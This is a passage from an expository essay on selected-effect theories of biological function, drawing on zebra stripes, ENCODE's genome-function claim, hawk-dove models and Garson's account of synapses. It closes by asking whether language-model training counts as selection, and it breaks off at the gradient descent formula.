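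These experiments show that stripes have a causal role function in deterring flies. To show that this is also their selected function, biologists need evidence that deterring flies helped earlier zebras survive and breed. African horseflies carry diseases that kill zebras, including African horse sickness. UC Davis' *Scientists Solve the Riddle of Zebras' Stripes*, a statement on the 2014 study, adds that zebra hair is shorter than the mouthparts of biting flies, so zebras may be especially easy to bite. These facts make a good case for selection, although none of the experiments measured survival.

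It is less clear which feature of the zebra's coat selection favoured. *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* (Caro, Fogg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which horses wore coats with various patterns. Flies landed 13 times as often on plain grey as on a regular black-and-white check, and stripes with stronger contrast kept more flies off. The team's working hypothesis is that large dark patches attract horseflies, and that thin, sharp stripes break these patches up. If so, horseflies explain why zebras are not plain brown, but checks or fine spots might have protected them just as well.

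Ireland and Ruxton judge that the fly hypothesis has the strongest support, but they list several observations that it does not easily explain. Other African grazers suffer from flies and have no stripes. Mountain zebras and Grevy's zebras live in drier places with fewer flies, and both lack stripes on the belly, where some horseflies like to feed. Ireland and Ruxton propose that stripes also help wildebeest and other animals find zebras and form mixed herds, which are safer from lions. Nobody has yet tested this idea. Even if it is right, stripes could still have been selected partly because they deter flies, since selection can favour a trait for more than one effect.

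### Combining two observations

A calculation with invented figures shows how different observations combine. Let F be the hypothesis that selection maintained stripes because they deterred flies, and C the hypothesis that it did so because they hid zebras from predators. O₁ is the observation that stripes are commoner where horseflies thrive and no commoner in woodland. O₂ is the observation, which Ireland and Ruxton mention, that zebras don't freeze or hide when a predator is near. Suppose that O₁ has a probability of 0.6 under F and 0.1 under C, and O₂ has a probability of 0.5 under F and 0.25 under C. If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, their probabilities multiply:

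likelihood ratio = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.3 / 0.025 = 12

The two observations together are 12 times as probable if selection favoured stripes for deterring flies as they are if it favoured them for camouflage. O₁ contributes a factor of 6 and O₂ a factor of 2. O₂ has only an even chance of occurring under the fly hypothesis, but it still supports that hypothesis because it is less probable under the camouflage hypothesis. Someone who initially thought camouflage three times as probable as flies should now think flies four times as probable as camouflage.

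The observations might not be independent. Perhaps stripes hide zebras by blurring into grey at a distance on open grassland. In that case, stripes would not be more common in woodland, and zebras would have little reason to freeze or hide. If the probability of O₂ under C is then 0.5 given O₁, the combined ratio is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, and the second observation adds no evidence.

The ratio also depends on which rival hypothesis is considered. If stripes cooled zebras, they should be more common in warm places, which are often good for horseflies too. O₁ might then also have a probability of 0.6 under the cooling hypothesis, so it would not count against cooling, even though it counts heavily against camouflage.

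### Selection in the laboratory

Fruit flies and bacteria, unlike zebras, breed fast enough for laboratory selection. In one experiment, biologists exposed adult fruit flies to dry air in each generation and bred from those that survived longest. They did this in five populations and kept five others as controls. After more than 120 generations, the selected flies survived dry air two to three times as long as the controls. The selected flies contained more water and lost it more slowly, but they died at the same level of dehydration as the controls.

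Chance is unlikely to produce such a large difference between two sets of five populations, and the experimenters knew how they had chosen the parents of each generation. They could therefore infer that selection for surviving in dry air had caused the flies to store more water. This inference is much more secure than any about the ancestors of zebras.

But even here, selection also acted in ways the experimenters had not planned, and someone who knew only the breeding plan would have missed them. The selected flies took in most of their extra water as larvae, which the experimenters had never exposed to dry air, and fewer of these larvae survived. Few adult males outlived the dry spell, so selection favoured males that mated before it began. The control flies had water but no food during the same period, which mildly selected them for resistance to starvation.

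A laboratory result may also differ from what happened in nature. Desert species of fruit fly lose water slowly, like the selected flies, but they don't contain more water than species from damper places. They seem to tolerate dehydration better instead. The experiment therefore shows what selection for surviving drought can produce, but gives only weak evidence about how desert flies evolved. Experimenters can at least repeat the selection, sometimes from frozen ancestors with bacteria, much as engineers can rerun an AI model's training.

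### Selection in living populations

Biologists can also measure selection in the wild. They mark individuals, record a trait and see which individuals survive or breed. The simplest measure is the selection differential:

S = average trait value among survivors − average trait value in the whole population beforehand

In an invented example, stripes cover an average of 60 per cent of the legs of 200 zebra foals. A year later, the average among the 120 surviving foals is 63 per cent, so the selection differential, S, is 3 percentage points. Foals with more striping survived better, but the striping may not have been the reason. The genes that increase striping might also strengthen the immune system.

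A field experiment could help separate these explanations. Biologists could choose foals at random, paint over their leg stripes, and paint the legs of other foals without hiding the stripes. If hiding the stripes led to more bites and deaths, but made no difference in places without biting flies, that would be strong evidence that selection now favours stripes because they deter flies.

Such studies take a lot of work, so the samples are often small, and a single drought can change the result. They also measure selection in the present. Past selection may have been different, or may have removed the variation that biologists need to study. If every foal now has fully striped legs, biologists have no natural differences in leg striping to compare with survival.

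Selection can be hard to detect even where variation remains. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird with three kinds of male, one of which looks like a female and makes up about 1 per cent of males. Selection can keep a rare form in a population if the form does better when it is rarer. Once the forms reach stable proportions, they have equal success on average, so a biologist who compared them then might conclude that selection was not acting. To detect it, she would have to see how a form's success changed when it became rarer or more common than usual.

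### Conserved DNA and the ENCODE dispute

DNA can preserve evidence of selection over tens of millions of years. Mutations change its chemical letters, called bases. When a mutation at some position harms an animal, its carriers leave fewer offspring, and the mutation tends to disappear. This process, called purifying selection, makes important positions differ less between species than unimportant ones. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls this a survivorship bias.

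The method needs many species because a base can stay unchanged by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a base free from selection would change twice on average across the family tree of the species in a study. The probability that it never changed is e⁻², or about 0.14, so finding it unchanged is only weak evidence of selection. If more species raise the expected number of changes to ten, the probability falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. Even then, about 136,000 of three billion unselected bases would be unchanged by chance.

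ENCODE based its 2012 claim that 80.4 per cent of human DNA is functional on biochemical activity, such as cells copying a stretch of DNA into RNA or proteins binding to it. Doolittle and Brunet (2017) object in *On causal roles and selected effects* that although important genes show such activity, it doesn't follow that all DNA showing it is important. Some of the activity is accidental. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to concluding from a road accident that a car's bonnet has the function of harming pedestrians.

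Estimates based on conservation are far lower. In 2014, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* used DNA insertions and deletions to estimate the share now under purifying selection, with a 95 per cent interval of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. In 2020, *A comparative genomics multitool for scientific discovery and conservation* compared 240 species and could individually identify 3.1 per cent of human bases as under such selection. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* reports the same project's 2023 estimate that about 13 per cent of the genome is under some degree of purifying selection. It also reports that 3.53 per cent of bases individually pass a strict test.

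The 3.53 and 13 per cent figures are compatible, because statistics can show that selection has affected a large set of bases without showing which ones. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, also from 2020, gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent across evolutionary studies. Methods that allow for fast-changing but still important DNA tend to give higher figures. The 2023 estimate of 13 per cent is about a sixth of ENCODE's.

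Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defend ENCODE by questioning conservation as a measure of function. To tell whether a sequence has changed unusually slowly, biologists need to know how fast DNA changes without selection. They often estimate this rate from the remains of transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Mattick and Dinger call this circular because it assumes that these remains have no function. They add that DNA that regulates genes can change a great deal and still function. Both points are reasons to suspect that conservation-based estimates of how much of the genome is functional are too low.

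But critics of ENCODE have another argument, which doesn't rely on transposons being useless. The lungfish genome is about 36 times the size of ours, while the Japanese pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as humans and roughly as many protein-coding genes. If humans need most of their DNA, it is hard to see why a pufferfish needs so little or a lungfish so much. The comparison makes 80 per cent implausible as an estimate of how much human DNA selection has favoured for its effects on the organism, though it doesn't establish an exact percentage.

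Conservation shows that a sequence matters but not what it does. It can also miss DNA that matters only for its bulk, for instance by affecting the size of the cell nucleus, because selection would not preserve the exact sequence. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, admit that a function in the strict sense will often be difficult or impossible to establish, and conclude that biologists should not take such a function for granted.

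Even a conserved sequence may not have spread because of what it now does. Doolittle and Brunet imagine a gene that could neutralise a toxin that does not yet exist. A second gene later begins to make the toxin, so losing the first gene becomes harmful and purifying selection preserves it. For Doolittle and Brunet, neutralising the toxin is not the first gene's selected function, because selection never favoured the gene's spread for that effect. Philosophers who count recent maintenance by selection can say that it is. Both sides can agree on everything that happened, so more DNA evidence would not settle the disagreement.

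### When two properties are equally fit

A frog snaps at flies and at other small dark things that move. Suppose that where its ancestors lived, every small dark moving thing was a fly. The frog's visual system might have the function of detecting flies, or of detecting small dark moving things. Every ancestor that detected one also detected the other and got the same meals, so the two properties were equally fit. Even a complete record of which frogs survived would therefore be equally probable under either description, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

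The function biologists assign to a frog's visual system affects what counts as an error. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, the system has failed if its function is to detect flies, but has worked correctly if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

Sober's distinction between selection of a thing and selection for a property rules out properties that made no difference, but it can still leave several that did. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, discusses nerve cells that guide a dragonfly towards its prey, which he supposes for simplicity is always a mosquito. Mosquitoes were small, nutritious and not poisonous, and each of these properties helped the dragonfly's ancestors benefit from catching them.

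Artiga separates this from the question of whether the nerve cells represent the mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Millikan can answer that question by looking at what *uses* the signal. The muscles that steer the dragonfly succeed when there is a mosquito to catch, so the signal represents the mosquito rather than the light. But this doesn't settle which of the mosquito's properties the signal represents.

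Sometimes biologists can find a place where the properties come apart. If some of the frog's ancestors had lived among drifting dark seeds, frogs that ignored the seeds would have wasted less effort. The spread of more selective frogs there would be evidence that selection favoured catching flies over snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Where the properties never came apart, biologists have to choose between them in some other way, and three methods can give different answers:

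- **Counterfactual.** A biologist can ask what would have happened if the small dark things had been seeds. Snapping at them would not have fed the frogs, which suggests that the function is to detect flies.
- **Comparative.** Suppose related frogs that eat beetles or ants have the same visual system. The system then goes with small dark moving prey in general, which suggests a broader function than detecting flies.
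- **Organisational.** A biologist can ask how the parts of the frog divide up the work of feeding. The eye responds to size, darkness and movement, the tongue catches the object and the gut digests it. On this division, the visual system's function is to detect small dark moving things.

The methods give different answers because they explain different things. The counterfactual method explains why the visual system was beneficial, the comparative method explains why some species have it, and the organisational method explains how it contributes to feeding. A biologist's answer therefore depends partly on what she wants to explain.

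This is awkward for Garson, who holds that functions don't depend on anyone's interests or research agenda. A defender of the selected effects theory could accept that history leaves some functions indeterminate, so that there is no fact about whether the frog's visual system is for detecting flies or small dark moving things. History would still rule out many other descriptions, such as detecting predators. The defender could instead add a rule for choosing among equally fit properties, but would then have to justify that rule with something other than the record of selection.

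## Whether selected effects explain the traits that have them

Defenders of the selected effects theory often claim that it alone lets a trait's function explain why the trait exists. Neander held that koalas have pouches because pouches protect their young. Garson argues that biologists who say zebra stripes are for deterring flies are often trying to explain why zebras have stripes. A causal role function doesn't depend on a trait's history, so it doesn't explain why the trait exists.

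Evolutionary biologists know a good deal about how traits spread, so philosophers can check whether selected functions explain those traits. In 2022, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argued in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* that selected functions explain traits only when selection runs in an unusually simple way. Amundson and Lauder had earlier objected that biologists know too little about past selection, but the 2022 objection would stand even if biologists had a complete record of it.

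### Selection in changing conditions

Christie and colleagues combine the best-known definitions into one with four conditions. An effect is a trait's function if ancestors varied in the trait, having the trait made the effect more likely, the effect gave some ancestors more offspring than an available alternative would have, and the resulting selection has influenced how common the trait is now.

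A simplified example with zebras easily meets these conditions. If flies always prefer plain coats, stripes spread until every zebra has them, and "stripes are for deterring flies" fairly summarizes why.

Now suppose the flies evolve too, and a fly feeds best by specialising in the most common pattern. Stripes would then deter flies only while stripes were rare. If zebras were the flies' only hosts and both species evolved at similar speeds, stripes would repeatedly spread, lose their advantage and decline. They would attract bites for about half the time. Deterring flies would still meet the four conditions, but a biologist explaining how common stripes are would have to describe the whole cycle. Christie and colleagues don't suggest that real zebras have this history.

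Variable weather causes a similar difficulty. In another of their examples, good and bad years are equally common. One type of organism has a relative reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a cautious type has an output of 0.71 in both. The cautious type has the lower average, 0.71 against 0.75, but output compounds from year to year. Over one good year and one bad year, the cautious type multiplies by 0.71², or about 0.504, and the other type by 0.5. After a century split evenly between good and bad years, the cautious type has grown about 1.5 times as much as the other. Caution helps only in bad years, but the bad years alone can't explain the cautious type's success, which also depends on how little it loses in good years.

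### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, makes the objection precise. Animals meet in random pairs and compete for a prize that adds 2 to the winner's reproductive success. Hawks fight for it, and a hawk that loses a fight suffers injuries that reduce its reproductive success by 4. Doves never fight, so a dove leaves the prize to a hawk and shares it with another dove. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, so the average change in each one's reproductive success is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

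| Payoff to | when it meets a hawk | when it meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

If p is the fraction of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

hawk: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 + (1 − p) = 1 − p

The two payoffs are equal, at 0.5 each, when p = 1/2. When hawks make up a fifth of the population, they get 1.4 and doves get 0.8, so hawks spread. When hawks make up four fifths, they get −0.4 and doves get 0.2, so hawks decline. Selection therefore holds the population at half hawks. In general, the stable fraction of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, if the cost exceeds the value.

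When hawks do well, they do so by taking prizes from doves, so taking prizes from doves is the selected function of hawkish behaviour. But this function doesn't explain why half the animals are hawks. It would be the same if each injury reduced fitness by 8 units or by 1, but hawks would settle at a quarter of the population in the first case and replace doves altogether in the second.

Taking prizes from doves helps explain why there are any hawks. Suppose a hawk got only 1 from a dove, as another dove would, but hawks still injured each other. A hawk's average payoff would be −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p, which is less than a dove's 1 − p however few hawks there are, so selection would eliminate hawks.

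A real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds have high testosterone and drive black-headed birds out of nest holes, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising their young. Black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one. In models of these finches, an all-red-headed population can collapse because the birds fight too much to raise enough young. Christie and colleagues conclude that even the existence of red-headed finches depends on how the two types interact, and that explaining the red-headed birds' aggression by its function omits this interaction.

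They expect defenders to answer that the theory is a good simple starting point. But simple models can mislead when they leave out something important. In the early 1990s, models supported the idea that inheriting mitochondria from one parent drove the evolution of mating types, the forerunners of sexes. The modellers had accidentally removed an effect by which a type does worse as it becomes more common. In 2013, other researchers restored the effect and reached the opposite conclusion.

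### Signals and representation

The objection matters most to philosophers who use selected functions to explain representation. Millikan, Neander and Nicholas Shea hold, in different ways, that what a signal or brain state represents depends on what it was selected to do. This approach, called teleosemantics, is meant to explain mistakes, since a signal can fail to do what it was selected to do.

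Christie and colleagues argue that signals are especially unlikely to evolve in the simple way. An alarm call is useless unless other animals respond to it, and responding is useless unless the calls are usually true. Callers and listeners are therefore part of each other's environment, and each changes as the other evolves. The simple account works best when one side does not change. For example, some orchids imitate the shape and scent of a female wasp, and male wasps keep trying to mate with them. Deceiving the wasp explains the orchid's shape very well, but deception is an awkward model for communication in general.

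### Stable and unstable populations

*Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, by Matthewson and Lean, introduces eight commentaries on the paper. Several commentators objected that a selected function was only ever supposed to be part of the explanation.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, points out that even for the simplified zebras, a full explanation of their stripes would also mention the mutation, its genetic basis and the alternatives available. Okasha values the theory because it makes claims about functions objective. Somebody who knew a trait's complete history could work out its function, and it doesn't matter if nobody could work out the history from the function. On this view, it is not a problem that hawks have the same function whether an injury lowers fitness by 1, 4 or 8 units.

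He also argues that hawks and doves are well adapted once the population is stable. When half the animals are hawks, neither type would do better by behaving like the other, so each is making what game theorists call a best response to the rest of the population. The population as a whole could still do better, since each animal gets 0.5 but would get 1 if all were doves.

Christie and colleagues described a case in which hawks, here red-headed finches, seem to have no function. Red-headed finches settle somewhere new, black-headed finches arrive later, and the proportion of red heads falls from 100 per cent to its stable level. Red-headed birds never had more offspring than black-headed birds. Okasha replies that selection can maintain a trait as well as spread it. If red-headed birds stopped winning nest holes, selection would quickly remove them.

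Okasha finds a more serious problem in populations that never reach a stable state. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Aggressive orange males defeat blue males, blue males defeat yellow ones, and yellow males, which look like females, sneak matings in the territories of orange ones. The three types rise and fall in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. At any moment, most males use a strategy that is not the best response to the others. Okasha thinks these strategies have no functions, but the theory assigns functions to all three because selection sometimes favoured each one. If defenders of the theory required a trait to be useful now, functions would appear and disappear over the cycle.

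Okasha is more optimistic about signals. The simplest model has two situations, two signals and two responses, and the sender and the receiver both benefit when the response suits the situation. If the situations are equally common, reliable signalling always evolves and is stable. With three or more situations, the population sometimes ends up using one signal for several of them. Opposed interests can keep the population from settling at all. Okasha thinks these failures do little harm to teleosemantics, because where no reliable system evolves, the signals mostly represent nothing.

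His reply is convincing for stable populations, but it gives up part of the original claim. Christie and colleagues object that rival theories can also partly explain why a trait exists. A heart's contribution to keeping an animal alive is surely relevant to why the heart is still there. Even so, the selected effect explains more specifically why animals with this trait were not replaced by animals with an available alternative.

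### The choice of alternative

Zachary Gabor, another commentator, agrees that a partial explanation is enough, but thinks the finches show that defenders have neglected the comparison with alternatives that every selected function involves. Gabor thinks Christie and colleagues chose the wrong comparison. Being better than black-headed finches at evicting rivals doesn't explain why red-headed finches persist, because black-headed finches don't compete in that way. The relevant comparison is with red-headed finches that were worse at evicting rivals. If selection removed those birds, then evicting rivals is what the red-headed birds' hormones are for.

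In the game, when half the population are hawks and half are doves, an ordinary hawk gets 0.5 on average. A feeble hawk that fights other hawks but gets only 1 from a dove averages 0, so selection favours ordinary hawks over feeble ones even when hawks and doves do equally well. Whether feeble red-headed finches ever existed is an empirical question. Biologists could look for inherited differences in fighting ability among red-headed birds and see whether the better fighters raise more young.

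### Individuals and populations

Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, argues that Christie and colleagues changed the subject. Millikan and Neander wanted to explain why a particular animal has a trait, but the revised definition concerns how common the trait is. A particular finch has its aggressive hormones partly because its ancestors had them, won nest holes and left descendants. This is true whether red-headed birds make up a quarter of the population or all of it.

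Kingsbury treats peppered moths in the same way. On the usual account, pale moths were harder for birds to see on clean tree trunks, and dark moths were harder to see after soot had blackened the trunks. Both colours have the function of camouflage, although dark moths are poorly camouflaged in a clean forest. To explain fully why a pale moth exists today, a biologist would also have to say how its ancestors survived the sooty years, but that survival isn't part of its colour's function.

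Kingsbury's defence depends on Neander being right in a dispute with Sober. Sober denied that natural selection explains why an individual has the traits it has, since selection only affects which individuals survive and breed, and Neander argued against him. Some defenders of the theory also can't use Kingsbury's defence, because Paul Griffiths's 1993 definition was explicitly about the proportion of a population that has a trait. The disagreement is about what the definition is meant to explain, and population counts won't resolve it.

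### Functions in a theory of content

Shea (2022), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, defends a narrower use of the theory, which is to explain what makes a representation correct. He looks for outcomes that natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. Outcomes stabilised by natural selection occur now because they contributed to survival and reproduction in the past. Focusing on past successes makes sense for this purpose, because an accurate representation is supposed to explain why behaviour succeeds.

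Shea imagines a red-headed finch with one internal signal that correlates with the presence of another finch and a second that correlates with nest sites. When both occur, the bird attacks. In the past, attacking led to more offspring when the nest site was good and the other bird was passive and black-headed. Shea concludes that the first signal represents a passive finch and the second a good nest site. Attacks on other red-headed birds help to explain how common red heads are, but they are not the successes that determine what the signals mean.

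He handles variable weather by distinguishing between traits. Suppose a plant produces some seeds that germinate in their first year and others that wait until the second. A first-year seed has the function of germinating in the first year, and it succeeds if it rains then. The plant's habit of producing both kinds has a different function, to produce a mixture, which helped because there were both drought years and good years. Treating the habit itself as the trait restores much of the information that Christie and colleagues found missing from the account.

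Shea also disagrees with Okasha about cycles. An orange-throated lizard's ability to defeat blue males may keep the orange type from dying out, even though the type is often in decline. If so, Shea would have grounds for giving the ability a function. Biologists can find out whether the ability has this effect, but they can't determine by observation whether preventing extinction is enough for a function when most of the population would do better with another strategy.

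### Why only the helpful effects count

Suppose the commentators are right that a selected function need only be part of the explanation. In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, Dewey asks why one part should count as the function rather than another. Hawks, for example, make up half the population because they take prizes from doves and because they injure one another. Both effects are needed to explain that proportion, but only one counts as a function.

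Defenders of the theory could say that injuring one another is not the kind of effect that could be a function. Dewey answers that this undermines the reason for holding the theory. Its defenders singled out functions because selected effects were supposed to explain so much, so they can't then justify singling out selected effects by saying that these make good functions.

Neander had suggested another reason, which is that organs can go wrong in countless ways but work properly in only a few, so biologists can generalise about bodies only by describing how they work properly. Dewey objects that this assumes selection has pushed the whole species towards one design, which it has not done with the finches. She grants that Shea's reason might work for representations, but most traits with selected functions, such as stripes, don't represent anything.

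The hawk-dove game suggests a further answer. There would be more hawks if they stopped injuring one another, but none if they stopped taking prizes from doves. The prizes therefore have a special role in explaining why hawks exist, but not in explaining why they are half the population. This justifies singling out the helpful effect only when the question is why a trait exists. Dewey and her opponents can agree on every payoff, so her challenge is about the purpose of the definition.

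### Selection in degrees

Selection can be strong or weak, but people usually speak as if a trait either has a function or doesn't. Kingsbury discusses John Matthewson's 2020 argument about this mismatch. Selection has favoured nostril hairs because they keep out particles, but it has far more strongly favoured the channels that move chloride ions across cell membranes. Failure of these channels causes cystic fibrosis. Matthewson sees no biological reason to set the cutoff for having a function at any particular strength of selection, so he thinks defenders of the selected effects theory may have to accept that functions come in degrees too.

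Kingsbury proposes that any amount of selection is enough to give a trait a function. Matthewson rejects this because it would create a vast number of functions, and so many new ways for a body to be dysfunctional. He worries that people could then label behaviour they disapprove of as disease. Kingsbury replies that many supposed counterexamples still fail. For example, holding up spectacles isn't a function of noses, because nobody had fewer children for lack of a nose to hold up their glasses.

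The same reply helps with heart sounds. Christie and colleagues warn that, on a weak enough reading of the theory, making a noise would become a function of the heart because stethoscopes have saved lives. But Kingsbury's proposal also requires that people with quieter hearts left fewer descendants because doctors missed their illnesses, and that the difference in loudness was heritable.

Using the point at which chance outweighs selection as the threshold for a function has two problems. The boundary is gradual, and it depends on population size, so the function of nostril hairs would depend on how many ancestors people had. Biologists can measure how strong selection is, but whether weak selection is enough for a "function" depends on what doctors and philosophers need the word for.

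### Physical work

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) make four criticisms of the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. Two apply only to versions that allow any inherited effect to be a function. These versions can't explain why the heart's red colour has no function, since children inherit it along with the heart's ability to pump. Definitions that require selection *for* an effect avoid this problem, because redness did not help hearts to spread.

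The other two criticisms apply to every version of the theory, including those that extend it to learning. García-Valdecasas and Deacon compare selection to a sieve that lets some organisms through and blocks others. The organisms do all the physical work of staying alive and producing the surplus offspring that selection acts on. A theory that defines functions by selection therefore leaves out what makes functions effective. They also see a regress, because today's heart gets its function from earlier hearts, which must have got theirs from hearts earlier still.

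Defenders can avoid the regress because the definition requires only that earlier hearts pumped, not that pumping was their function. The first hearts could pump, and so help their owners, before selection had given them a function. The point about work is correct, but defenders can accept it. They use selection to identify which of the heart's effects is its function, and they can leave physiologists to explain how the heart produces that effect.

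García-Valdecasas and Deacon would rather define function by the work an organism does, from moment to moment, to resist its tendency to break down. For example, the heat a mammal produces offsets the heat it loses through its skin. They acknowledge that this resembles Cummins's account and may need defending against similar objections, such as the difficulty over hearts that have stopped. The two sides agree on how hearts pump and how selection acts on them, but disagree about whether a definition of function should describe the present activity of organisms or sort their effects by history.

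### Development

Developmental biologists have also questioned how much selection explains. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, criticizes versions of the theory that treat selection as an outside force and the only source of adaptation. He argues that some traits are neither products of selection nor accidents. They arise like the roughly triangular spaces between arches on columns, which appear whether or not the architect wants them. For example, animals descended from the first four-limbed vertebrates may have four limbs because of how embryos develop, rather than because four limbs were better than six.

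A selected effects theorist can say that such features have no function, since the theory does not imply that every trait has one. But the evidence can still refute particular claims about function. If embryos could not have developed six limbs, there were no six-limbed variants to select against, so having four limbs was not selected over having six. Biologists can investigate this by studying how limbs form and which variations occur.

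Rama's other examples are useful traits that appear before selection has acted on them. When the plant *Polygonum cespitosum* invaded North America, it responded to the new conditions with large changes in its form and reproduction, and the new variants soon spread. Garson holds that a new trait has no function until selection has taken place, while Rama thinks that development can give it one from the start. Millikan's treatment of the chameleon's new skin patterns offers a compromise, since a new form of the plant could likewise get its function from the plant's capacity to adjust its growth. For this to work, past selection must have favoured that capacity because it produced forms that suited the conditions, which botanists would have to establish for *Polygonum*.

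## Whether training is a selection process

When a word recurs in a text, a language model's induction heads copy what followed it earlier. Copying is their selected function only if the training updates that produced them count as selection. Philosophers disagree about what selection requires, and different training methods meet different requirements.

### Variants, copies and success

*Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat, 2021) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: the members of a species vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The traditional selected effects theory, as Millikan and Neander developed it, relies on all three.

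The condition about offspring is the hardest to apply outside biology. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff 2023) sets out Millikan's general account of copying, in which B reproduces A if B resembles A in some respect because of A, and would have been correspondingly different if A had been different. A photocopy reproduces the marks on a page in this sense. A man's left arm doesn't reproduce his father's, because he would have been born with a left arm even if his father had lost his own in childhood. Genes reproduce earlier genes, and hearts belong to a family of copies indirectly, because they are produced by copied genes whose function is to build them.

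For copying to give something a function, some variants must do better than others because of what they do. The Earth's position and velocity this year reproduce last year's in Millikan's sense, but they have no function.

### Selection without copying

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, can acquire functions by selection even though they have no offspring. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to be reproduced, or just retained, over rivals in a population.

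In one of Garson's examples, an octopus has a nerve cell that responds to crabs. One of the cell's synapses triggers attack and another triggers retreat. They are equally strong, so the octopus attacks half the time. It attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain weakens the attack synapse. From then on the octopus usually retreats. Garson concludes that the other synapse has the function of causing retreat. Describing the synapse this way helps explain why it is there, separates its function from its accidental effects, and leaves room for it to malfunction. People accept the traditional theory for the same reasons, so Garson thinks they have no good reason to insist that functions require copying.

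Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, distinguishes selection from "construction", in which a synapse grows stronger simply because it is often active. Experiments on kittens in the 1960s illustrate the difference. About 80 per cent of the cells in a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. When the experimenters covered one eye for the first months of life, most cells came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone could not explain this, because kittens raised in the dark kept nearly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes. The synapses serving the open eye had apparently outcompeted those serving the covered one.

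### Rocks and populations

Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so a beach ends up with mostly hard rocks. In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) calls this sorting rather than selection, because rocks don't reproduce, and denies that their hardness has a function. But if being retained is enough to give a trait a function, resisting erosion seems to be the function of a rock's hardness.

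Garson originally answered that scattered rocks are not a population, since the fate of one doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson replied that each member of a population must affect many others, not only its neighbours. The philosopher Brandon Conley countered with rocks in a shaking machine, where any rock can hit any other. Bourrat points out that even on an ordinary beach, pebbles small enough for each wave to lift and mix would be a population, while a pile of larger rocks would not.

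Bourrat also thinks the restriction to interacting populations is arbitrary. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster becomes more common, although neither affects the other. Biologists call this natural selection, and their simplest models of selection leave out interaction. Bourrat therefore accepts that resisting erosion is a function of rocks, but an uninteresting one, because rocks last without multiplying and their numbers only fall. When things multiply, a useful change can spread and later changes can build on it, which is how selection produces eyes. He proposes measuring functions by degree, with rocks scoring far below hearts. This is consistent, but it still implies that a rock malfunctions slightly when it erodes, and geologists don't think of erosion that way.

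Roloff objects that Garson can't say where a population ends. The octopus's two synapses affect each other's survival, but they also affect the survival of the octopus, and so of the nerve cells in other octopuses that compete with it for food. If all these cells belong to one population, it is unclear why comparing the two synapses should explain why one of them is there. Roloff adds that retention explains less than reproduction. Retention can explain why a particular synapse still exists, but nearly all the synapse's properties persist together, whereas natural selection can spread one trait through a population without spreading others. He concludes that functions acquired through retention are at best a marginal case.

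In 2024, Garson amended his definition. The members of a population must now be of the same type, and they must affect each other's prospects by using a common resource in a way that changes how much of it the others can use. Animals round a water hole meet this condition, whether they push each other aside or help each other drink. Rocks in a shaking machine do not, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one takes nothing the soft one needs. Garson defends the use of interaction by arguing that it doesn't depend on anyone's choices, whereas an ecologist who speaks of "the wolves of northern Idaho" has chosen the population's boundaries. He also notes that requiring reproduction would not remove all the odd cases, because some clay crystals may reproduce and vary without having functions.

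The amendment excludes the rocks and partly answers Roloff. Synapses may compete for a growth substance that their target cell releases, and synapses in another animal don't draw on that supply. But the two animals may share a food supply, so the boundary still depends on which resource counts. The amendment also excludes the bacteria in unlimited broth, a drawback that Garson had accepted in 2012. He says his theory gives a trait every function the traditional theory gives it, but this is true only if the traditional theory adopts the same restriction.

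### Learning by trial and learning by being told

Kingsbury keeps the requirement of copying and asks which kinds of learning meet it. The best candidate is the learning of a pigeon that pecks at various things in a box, gets food when it pecks a button, and comes to peck the button more often. Each rewarded peck seems to produce more pecks like it. The pecks may count as copies even though they all come from the same state of the pigeon's brain, because a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her daughter's either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions. Kingsbury concludes that this kind of learning may well be selection.

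Other cases are harder. Suppose a gardener tries one variety of tomato, then the same variety in more acidic soil, then adds nutrients as well, and finally gets good tomatoes. Each idea is a modified descendant of the one before. But the last idea survives without reproducing, because the gardener believes it and stops modifying it.

Someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France usually hasn't first tried out the belief that Lyon is the capital and found that it served them badly. Kingsbury says that this kind of learning is definitely not selection.

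Pre-training a language model resembles reading a book. The text supplies the correct next token regardless of what the model would have produced, so the model does not learn by trying out tokens and succeeding or failing.

### One network under gradient descent

In pre-training, a program changes the weights by gradient descent:

new weights = w − η∇L(w)

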